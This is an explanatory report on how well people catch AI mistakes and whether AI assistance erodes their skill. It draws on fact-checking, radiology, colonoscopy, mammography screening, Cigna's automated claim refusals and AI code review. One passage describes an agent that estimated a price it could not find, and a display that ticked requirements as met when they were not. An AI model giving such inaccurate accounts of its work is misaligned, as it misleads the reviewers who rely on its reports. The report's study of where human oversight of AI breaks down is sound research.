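| Search results only | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict only | better | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence score | better | worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | worse |
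| All of these and confidence score | 84% | worse |
| Two opposing arguments | no clear change | no clear change |

The formats that raised accuracy most where the AI was right also lowered it most where the AI was wrong. Raters who saw the AI's quotations, reasoning and verdict together were 86 percent accurate where the AI was right. Because the gains and losses from this format roughly cancelled out, that figure implies that they were right on fewer than half of the sentences the AI got wrong. Telling them how confident the AI was didn't prevent this, although the confidence scores were fairly accurate.

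Showing only the verdict helped when the AI was right and did no clear harm when it was wrong, but it didn't significantly raise overall accuracy. Only the quotations, shown with the search results, significantly raised it. An AI can find the right web page and still reach the wrong verdict, so a rater who reads the page can still get the right answer. The opposing arguments, a simple form of what researchers call debate, neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because raters ignored them.

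The raters also improved with practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1 percent to 82.7 percent in a later round. By then, seeing the assistant's evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence together made them significantly less accurate on the hard sentences than working unaided. An agency that tests an assistant on new staff could therefore buy one that makes its experienced staff less accurate.

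Seeing an AI's reasoning seems to have helped more in radiology. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help. A diagnosis with little or no explanation improved accuracy by 5.0 points and a ranked list of five possible diagnoses by 2.5, but either gain could have been due to chance.

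When GPT-4's reasoning led to a wrong diagnosis, the radiologists repeated it 30 percent of the time. They repeated a wrong diagnosis given without reasoning 25 to 31 percent of the time, depending on whether the brief text accompanying it was accurate. With the ranked list, they repeated a wrong first choice 63 to 80 percent of the time. The list seems to have made its first entry more persuasive, although doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one answer too early.

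Radiologists can compare each step of the reasoning with the scan and what they know, whereas Jain and colleagues' raters were often judging unfamiliar facts. That could explain why reasoning helped one group and misled the other, but the evidence for this difference is weak. The step-by-step version of GPT-4 got only four of the 20 cases wrong, so the 30 percent figure is based on those four. That version was also right more often than the others. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases that every version got right or every version got wrong, the advantage of the reasoning was no longer significant.

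In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a wider mix of tasks, including exam questions, fact-finding, long documents and spotting deception. On 122 questions where GPT-5-mini was unsure, they showed online participants its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Accuracy rose from 28.4 percent to 38.3 percent. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI's own answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be due to chance.

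The AI was right on 37.7 percent of these questions, so about two thirds of the improvement came from people adopting its correct answers. Unlike Jain and colleagues' raters, participants didn't get worse on questions the AI got wrong. Two suggestions may be safer than one, because the second can be right and a nearly correct one can be easy to fix. But participants tended to focus on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when it was correct.

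Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into parts and asking people to answer only those where the AI was unsure. This helped about equally whether the AI was right or wrong, but it failed completely at detecting deception. For instance, when the task was to judge whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the software produced questions about gardening, not about the AI's behavior.

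### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

Reviewers increasingly have to check work done by agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, such as browsing websites to compare prices. The reviewer can read the agent's record of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at a large technology firm, with 12 employees in each.

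In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it instead. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the correct answer.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tested three ways of summarising the record. Participants recognised 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. A flowchart can correctly show that the agent visited the right website even if the agent then copied the wrong price.

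The final study compared the original display with one that linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Average accuracy was 72.9 percent with the original display and 77.1 percent with the new one, but the reported averages imply that participants missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole difference came from two correct answers that participants rejected when using the original display.

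When participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 seconds with the original. Participants also felt more confident with the new display, especially when they were wrong. On a seven-point scale, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 when they accepted a wrong answer and fell from 5.0 to 4.7 when they accepted a correct one.

With the original display, people were noticeably less sure of their mistaken approvals than of their correct ones. An employer could have used that doubt to choose which decisions to send for a second review. With the new display, people were about as sure of mistaken approvals as of correct ones. The researchers suggest that the green ticks beside completed requirements may be the cause, since a requirement got a tick whenever the agent's record listed it as met, even if it wasn't. A study of 12 people can't measure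 such effects precisely, but its results are a reason not to judge an assistant by how fast and how sure reviewers become.

### Ignoring good advice

People also reject help that would have made them right. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases with their usual reference tools, and half of them could also use GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

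The trial didn't measure why. Physicians may have asked GPT-4 poor questions, stuck to their first impression or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The trial was also small and used a model released in 2023. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient-care tasks.

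The ChatBench workers showed the same pattern, giving the AI's evidence too little weight. In Jain and colleagues' most persuasive format, raters were too willing to accept the AI's mistakes, yet they still disagreed with it on about 14 percent of the sentences it had got right. The two failings can occur together because both come from being unable to tell good advice from bad. Telling such reviewers to be more sceptical will mostly replace wrongly accepted answers with wrongly rejected ones.

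### When the assistant does more good than harm

The net effect of an assistant depends on how often it is wrong. For example, a reviewer who is right 75 percent of the time alone might be right 90 percent of the time when the assistant recommends the correct verdict and 45 percent of the time when it recommends the wrong one. These figures are invented but similar in size to those in the experiments.

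| Assistant is wrong in | Reviewer alone | Reviewer with assistant | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of cases | 75% | 72.0% | 60% |
| 25% of cases | 75% | 78.8% | 75% |
| 10% of cases | 75% | 85.5% | 90% |
| 2% of cases | 75% | 89.1% | 98% |

The assistant makes the reviewer more accurate as long as it is wrong in less than a third of cases. She improves on the assistant's accuracy only if it is wrong in more than about 18 percent, so between those two error rates they do better together than either does alone. With an assistant that is wrong 2 percent of the time, she corrects about nine mistakes in every 1,000 cases but overturns 98 correct verdicts. Ignoring good advice can therefore cause more errors than automation bias once an assistant is very accurate.

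The calculation holds her behaviour fixed, which is unrealistic. As an assistant improves, people may overrule it less often, so they would wrongly overturn fewer than 98 verdicts. They would probably also catch a smaller share of its mistakes, because checking seems less worthwhile and rare errors are harder to notice.

The experiments don't show how far the catch rate would fall. The assistant was wrong on 30 percent of the test images in Dratsch's study, up to half of the cases in Qazi's trial and 62 percent of Xu and colleagues' hard questions. Frequent mistakes make the average effect of assistance look worse than it would be in practice, but they also give participants a chance to notice that the assistant is unreliable. Wrong decisions had no real consequences, which may have made people careless, but people who know that researchers are watching may check more than they would at work.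 Several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study said they wouldn't put as much effort into everyday tasks. The sessions were also too short to show whether reviewers lose skill over months of use.

A reviewer's average accuracy would barely fall if she caught far fewer of the assistant's mistakes. If the reviewer in the example caught 20 percent of them instead of 45 percent, and the assistant was wrong in 2 percent of cases, her accuracy would fall from 89.1 percent to 88.6 percent. An agency that audited 1,000 of her decisions would find about 20 in which the assistant had been wrong. She would have caught four of those mistakes instead of nine, and the agency would notice the drop only if it looked at those 20 cases separately.

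## Does working with an assistant weaken the reviewer's own skill?

The experiments on catching an AI's mistakes were too short to change what participants could do alone, but months of assisted work might. A referee learns to spot bad rulings by working through many cases, and if the assistant does more of that work, she may become slower at spotting them. Practice builds her skill and disuse reduces it, which is why Shumsky's model includes the preservation of expertise among the benefits of checking.

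### A saving now and a cost later

We can express this trade-off in minutes with the search model, where the referee takes an average of 5 minutes to find an error unaided and 1 minute with the assistant. Suppose a year of relying on the assistant doubles her unaided time to 10 minutes, and the contract then ends, so she has to work without it. The doubling is invented for illustration. The AI's error rate and the cost of each error are the same as before.

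| | Year 1: minutes per ruling | Year 1: escape rate | Year 2: minutes per ruling | Year 2: escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never uses the assistant | 14.4 | 0.85% | 14.4 | 0.85% |
| Uses it in year 1 only | 4.9 | 0.17% | 21.3 | 1.69% |

The minutes include her checking and repairs and the time other people spend on errors she misses. Using the assistant saves 9.5 minutes per ruling in the first year and adds 6.9 in the second. If she handles the same number of rulings each year, she saves time overall, but slightly more wrong rulings get through over the two years (18.6 instead of 16.9 at 1,000 rulings a year). The assistant stops saving time overall once she does about 1.4 unaided rulings for every assisted one.

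This assumes that she notices the decline and checks for longer. If she kept to the 8.9 minutes that used to be enough, 2.1 percent of rulings would still be wrong after her review. Her unaided skill also matters while the assistant is running, because she has to find any errors in its blind spot herself.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Endoscopists do a similar kind of search when they perform colonoscopies. They move a camera through the bowel looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and hospitals record the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres began using an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, as part of a trial in which the AI was on or off depending on the date. The same doctors therefore still did some examinations without it.

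Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared these unaided examinations with those done in the three months before AI was introduced. Detection fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience.

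With the AI on, the detection rate in the later months was 25.3 percent, no better than before the AI was introduced. Someone who compared only AI days with non-AI days would still conclude that the AI had helped. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit reported in randomised trials may reflect a similar decline in the unaided group. An agency that wants to know what an assistant adds should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy before they start using one.

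The study was observational, and the two periods differed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the heavier workload could explain the drop. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they can't tell a hurried examination from a less skilled one. Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, as it would if their earlier rates had been high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind)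 found per examination didn't change.

Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose their skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation" in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In their view, doctors practise the automated part of a task less and focus more on other parts, which is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. Replying to the letters, the researchers who ran the study described their work as "hypothesis-generating", and Sánchez also considers it an early signal.

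If the cause was habit, detection should recover once endoscopists stop using the AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

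| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the period of AI use than before it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI on other days. But the Norwegian result for experienced doctors is also compatible with a fall to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI hadn't helped those doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors had an average of 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

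Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues that found no decline in unaided detection, although learning over time makes that result harder to interpret too.

### Taking the AI away after ten minutes

Randomised experiments avoid the problem of differing patients, but they are much shorter. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three with 1,222 Americans recruited online, described in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In each experiment, about half the participants solved problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

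| Final three problems | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gaps in problems solved amount to 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations. The first is probably too large, because Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with AI could meet that cutoff by copying the AI's answers. The second experiment screened everyone with an unaided pretest, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping in that experiment was small enough to be chance.

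Participants who had never had the AI also got more practice, so part of the gap is skill that those with AI didn't gain rather than skill they lost. In the second experiment, 61 percent of those with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. They later solved 65 percent of the problems, 11 points below their own pretest score, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. Participants without AI scored about the same as on their pretest. However, people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task from the start.

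*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that how people use an assistant can be changed without restricting it. In August 2026, 704 people in Britain practised fractions and then took an unaided test. The assistant gave guidance by default and the full answer only on request. After each problem, some participants saw feedback on how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to notice next. Others earned fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for more help.

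| Group | Problems where they asked for the full answer | Score on unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that a participant asked for the full answer on a given problem (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half (1.51). The share of people who asked for a full answer at least once was about the same with feedback (38 percent) as without it (39 percent), so feedback seems mainly to have stopped people from asking repeatedly. Maier and colleagues found no evidence that the points changed either outcome, but the points were worth no money, so this is weak evidence about the effect of paying reviewers to work unaided.

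The AI-only group scored 3 points below the group without AI, a gap that chance could easily produce. The study is therefore better evidence that feedback improves learning with an assistant than that feedback prevents a large loss of skill. Feedback may also help a referee less if she has a full caseload, is trying to finish her rulings, and has no test coming.

### How similar workers can end up far apart

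These experiments can't show what happens when a person's reliance and skill keep affecting each other. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models that feedback. In the model, a worker has a skill level between 0 and 1 and delegates a share of her tasks to an AI. Feedback on the tasks she does herself raises her skill, more slowly as it approaches 1, and delegating tasks lets it decay. She compares results and delegates more while the AI does better than she does, and less once she does better.

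In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a worker's starting skill doesn't matter in the long run if she always delegates the same share of her tasks. With their illustrative values, where disuse erodes skill twice as strongly as practice builds it, a worker who always delegates 30 percent ends up with a skill of 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. If she adjusts the share herself, there are two stable outcomes. Either she becomes fully skilled and delegates nothing, or she loses her skill and delegates everything.

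Suppose the AI's skill is 0.5 and two workers both start at 0.4, one delegating 22 percent of her tasks and the other 26 percent. Because the AI is better, both delegate more at first, while practice on their remaining tasks improves their skill. The first worker overtakes the AI before her delegation reaches a third of her work, and then delegates less and less. The second reaches a third without having caught up. Beyond that point she practises too little to maintain her skill, so she falls further behind the AI and delegates still more. In these equations, a worker who starts at 0.4 follows the second path if she begins by delegating more than about 24 percent.

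The second worker gets better results at first than she would have without AI, so she has no warning. A more capable AI moves the dividing line down, and Huang and Vishnoi prove that the line reaches every starting point at some level of AI skill. A worker who would have kept her skill with a mediocre AI can therefore lose it with a good one. Novices are the most exposed, because even modest delegation is enough for them to lose skill.

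Huang and Vishnoi present the model as qualitative, not as an estimate. It assumes people get feedback on each task, but a referee may never learn whether a ruling she signed was wrong. Its extreme outcomes also follow from its assumptions, under which a person who never used AI would eventually become perfect. Its useful prediction is that averages may mislead, because if some reviewers keep their skill while others lose it, an agency needs to test people individually.

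### What a group of reviewers loses

Reviewers who use the same assistant may also become more alike. Fügener and colleagues found in 2021 that people advised by the same AI lose knowledge that the AI lacks. This harms a group more than its members' average accuracy would suggest, because a group's advantage comes from its members making different mistakes.

Suppose three referees on an appeals board each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right 89.6 percent of the time. Now all three get the same assistant, which is right 85 percent of the time, and adopt its answers. Each referee becomes 5 points more accurate, but they all make the same mistakes, so the majority is right only 85 percent of the time. In practice the loss would be smaller, because people would defer only some of the time and their mistakes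 would overlap even without AI. An audit of individual referees would still show only the improvement, unless it also checked whether anyone had disagreed with the assistant when it was wrong.

Reviews can converge even if no referee loses any skill, since a referee may know why the assistant is wrong and not say so. But if she stops using that knowledge, it may fade, and new referees would have fewer colleagues to learn it from. A profession could become unable to check its AI this way, though this is still a projection. Researchers have measured drops in unaided performance within minutes of using AI, and a possible drop over three months in one group of doctors. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up with daily use.

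The projection is most worrying for people who learn the job with an assistant from the start, but the little evidence on them from endoscopy is mildly reassuring. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors did no worse after using the AI than before. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied six endoscopists in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* and report that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. An endoscopist can look closely at each growth the AI marks, so the marks may teach her what to look for. A referee who receives a finished draft from an assistant may get much less practice at forming a judgment.

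## Does AI-assisted review work outside the laboratory?

AI-assisted review can work outside the laboratory. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists working with AI did 44 percent fewer mammogram readings, with no sign that they missed more cancers. But at the US health insurer Cigna, doctors signed computer-generated claim refusals in batches, spending an average of about a second on each. A software company that doubled its developers' output let AI take over much of the checking, and it's impossible to tell from the company's records whether more mistakes got through.

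Each organisation removed some human judgment to save effort. Learning what was lost requires finding out later about the errors that reviewers missed, and only the Swedish researchers had a reliable way to do that.

### One radiologist instead of two

In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard reading or AI-supported reading, and excluded only 19 from the analysis, according to HealthDay (2026). The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according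 to Lund University. The AI-supported system therefore combined sorting with flagging, levels 1 and 3 of the five levels of assistance.

A radiologist still read every mammogram in the trial, but most did not get a second reading. Screen-reading workload fell 44 percent in the 2023 interim results, according to ecancer, a cancer news service. If every examination got either one reading or two, about 88 percent got only one.

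Among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that Sánchez describes as not statistically significant. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the gap over the whole trial was wider and unlikely to be due to chance. The table adds the results that the researchers published in The Lancet in January 2026, as summarised in Epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

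| | Two radiologists, no AI | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity (share of known cancers found at screening) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

### Cancers that appear after the all-clear

An interval cancer is one that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) used interval cancers as the trial's test of whether AI-supported reading was safe.

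The test works because the radiologist who cleared a mammogram does not decide whether a tumour later grows and another doctor finds it. If the AI had merely made radiologists more likely to agree with it, both their agreement and the number of interval cancers would have risen. Nevada's success rate for unemployment rulings lacks a comparable independent check.

Not every interval cancer is a reviewer's mistake. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) had two radiologists re-examine the mammograms that preceded 429 interval cancers in southern Sweden and sort them into true negatives, minimal signs and false negatives. The true negatives had shown nothing to find. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of these, so they don't bias the comparison, but they make any percentage change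 in real misses look smaller. If half of the interval cancers in the two-radiologist group had been invisible on the earlier mammogram, the fall from 1.76 to 1.55 would mean about a quarter fewer real misses.

But that fall may be due to chance. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a cut of about a third to an 18 percent rise. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported reading was no more than a preset margin worse than reading by two radiologists, and they did. ecancer says that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in later years, which the trial didn't establish. According to RACGP, the Australian college of general practitioners, the AI group also had 16 percent fewer invasive,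 21 percent fewer large and 27 percent fewer aggressive interval cancers, but each figure comes from a subset of an already small number of cases.

Most of the rise in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from the fall in interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so with AI it is 6.4 out of 7.95. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only 0.21 fewer appeared afterwards. Since the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers to begin with, the other 1.2 were either still undiscovered in the two-radiologist group after two years or would never have caused trouble. Treating a harmless cancer is a harm of screening. The European panel notes that most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and hadn't reached the lymph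 nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. If the panel is right, the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find at the next screening.

### What the trial leaves open

The trial tested the marks and the sorting together, so it can't separate their effects. The marks may have helped radiologists enough to make up for the missing second reader. The trial also can't show that a second reader would have been useless, because nobody read the AI group's low-scoring examinations a second time.

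The result also comes from one version of one product, Transpara 1.7. An update can change which women get a second reader, even when the rule and the radiologists stay the same. When researchers ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 on the same mammograms, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, and version 1.7 to 87.1 percent. Under the trial's rule, version 1.7 would have sent the other 13 percent to a single reader. Neither version gave the top score to more than about 45 percent of interval cancers, which are the hardest to see, so more than half of those would also have had one reader.

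Other screening studies found similar detection results but addressed different questions. In Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study, replacing one of two radiologists with AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists did (a ratio of 1.04). In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support was associated with a 13.8 percent higher detection rate. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools these two studies with MASAI but advises against using the pooled figure because the studies differ too much. ScreenTrustCAD also tested AI as a third reader whose results the radiologists couldn't see, and three readers did better than two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. That arrangement protects the radiologists' independence but doesn't reduce the number of readings they do.

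Less experienced radiologists may do worse under the MASAI rule. Wrong suggestions misled inexperienced readers most in the mammogram experiment with planted errors, and a radiologist reading alone has no colleague to object. The effect of years of use is also unknown. If the same radiologists read for both groups, the comparison wouldn't show a loss of skill like the one suspected in the Polish colonoscopy study.

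### A signature in 1.2 seconds

Cigna's system removed far more. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. According to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, such a claim would typically go to a nurse and then to a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer. For cheap tests, this review cost more than paying the bill, so Cigna paid.

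In the early 2010s, Cigna introduced PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis). Staff listed tests and treatments, along with the illnesses for which the company would accept each one. The software compares the codes on a claim with the list, rejects claims that don't match and sends the refusals to a medical director to sign. This matching algorithm is much simpler than the AI systems in the other two cases. But the medical director is in the same position as a referee with a finished draft, so the case shows how little a signature can add even when the software is easy to understand.

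Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed refusals in batches without opening patient files, and one said that 50 took about ten seconds. Internal records showed more than 300,000 refusals over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of work for all the doctors together. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, refused 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken her about 40 hours at that speed. The counts come from a company spreadsheet whose PxDx column lists cases handled. Former doctors said the column meant refusals, and Cigna didn't answer detailed questions about it.

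Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was incorrect to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them. It says the system speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving correctly coded claims, and that patients don't lose care because the review happens after treatment. In a later statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), Cigna added that most patients pay nothing more after a refusal and that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm". PxDx isn't AI in the usual sense, but a rule that compares codes with a list is an algorithm. Cigna has also said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*.

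According to a 2014 company presentation, Cigna was paying for a certain nerve test without review, and officials estimated that adding it to the list would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. A proper review could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna would save money only by refusing claims without one. The referee in the search model looked at more rulings when checking became easier, but Cigna used easier refusals to deny kinds of claims it used to pay, without a doctor examining them.

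Wrongful refusals are the errors that matter here, and they come to light only if the patient objects. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and when he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the file and found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

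Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. That would be 15,000 appeals from 300,000 refusals, and even if every appeal succeeded, nobody would know how many of the other 285,000 refusals were wrong. People with strong cases or medical knowledge are probably more likely to appeal, so the success rate of appeals can't be used to estimate the error rate among the other refusals.

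### The lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. At the end of March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed part of the case, including the claims for denied benefits, but gave the plaintiffs leave to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). Hilton reports that three plaintiffs lacked standing because Cigna presented evidence that their claims had never gone through PxDx, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence in reply.

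Judge Drozd allowed the claim that Cigna breached its duty to plan members to proceed. Under their plans, a medical director decides what is medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement because they controlled the PxDx algorithm. Drozd replied that the plan doesn't let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He was ruling on the patients' allegations, and no court has yet found that Cigna's doctors worked this way.

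By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained after a third left the case, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and both sides were coordinating witness interviews with a similar class action in Connecticut, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million people. The last brief on that request is due in March 2027, and an earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A verdict on refusals from 2022 may therefore take five years, which is slow feedback on a review process.

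### Twice the code, fewer comments

At software companies, a colleague usually reviews each pull request, a proposed change to the code, before it is merged. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026.

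| | Before the drive | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers grew 1.5-fold. Because of this growth in volume, the number of pull requests that got a human comment still rose, by roughly two thirds on these figures. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved twice as many without comment as before.

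Automated review thus replaced part of human review, and late in the period the company began approving some changes automatically. He and colleagues compared developers before and after they adopted AI coding tools and treated the shift in review as part of the effect, so they have no estimate of how many bugs the AI reviewers caught or missed.

The people who still reviewed carefully didn't get faster. Among pull requests that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least about 63 hours from first commit to merge or close before the surge, 114 hours at the worst point, and 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by letting more changes bypass careful human review.

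### Two readings of a flat revert rate

The share of pull requests that revert an earlier change stayed flat and even fell slightly, though one might expect it to rise if weaker review were letting more bugs through. That may mean that the lost human reviews hadn't been catching much. About half of all pull requests already got an approval without comment before the drive, and an AI reviewer that reads every line could easily find more than a colleague who clicks "approve". He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written changes soon after merging them. Within a week, developers opened a bug fix in the same repository 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes, but they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often. They were busier in general, with little sign of more repair work.

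The same figures would also fit a company that now notices fewer of its mistakes. A revert requires someone to find the problem, trace it to a change and decide to undo that change instead of patching it. When fewer people read the code, fewer may find the problem. The revert rate is the share of all pull requests that undo something, so it doesn't show whether the changes that skipped human review were the ones that failed. With three times as many changes, a steady share also means many more reverts. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but He and colleagues didn't have the company's bug tracker, so they couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

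He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly but that slower damage remains possible. That seems right, because reverts and quick fixes wouldn't reveal a security hole that nobody has exploited yet, or code that becomes harder to change in two years.

Merge rates are even weaker evidence of quality, because more lenient review also raises them. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) uses them as a rough sign of quality and finds that pull requests written by people merged about 4 percent faster when GitHub's Copilot had reviewed them. That could mean the code was better or the reviewers were easier to satisfy.

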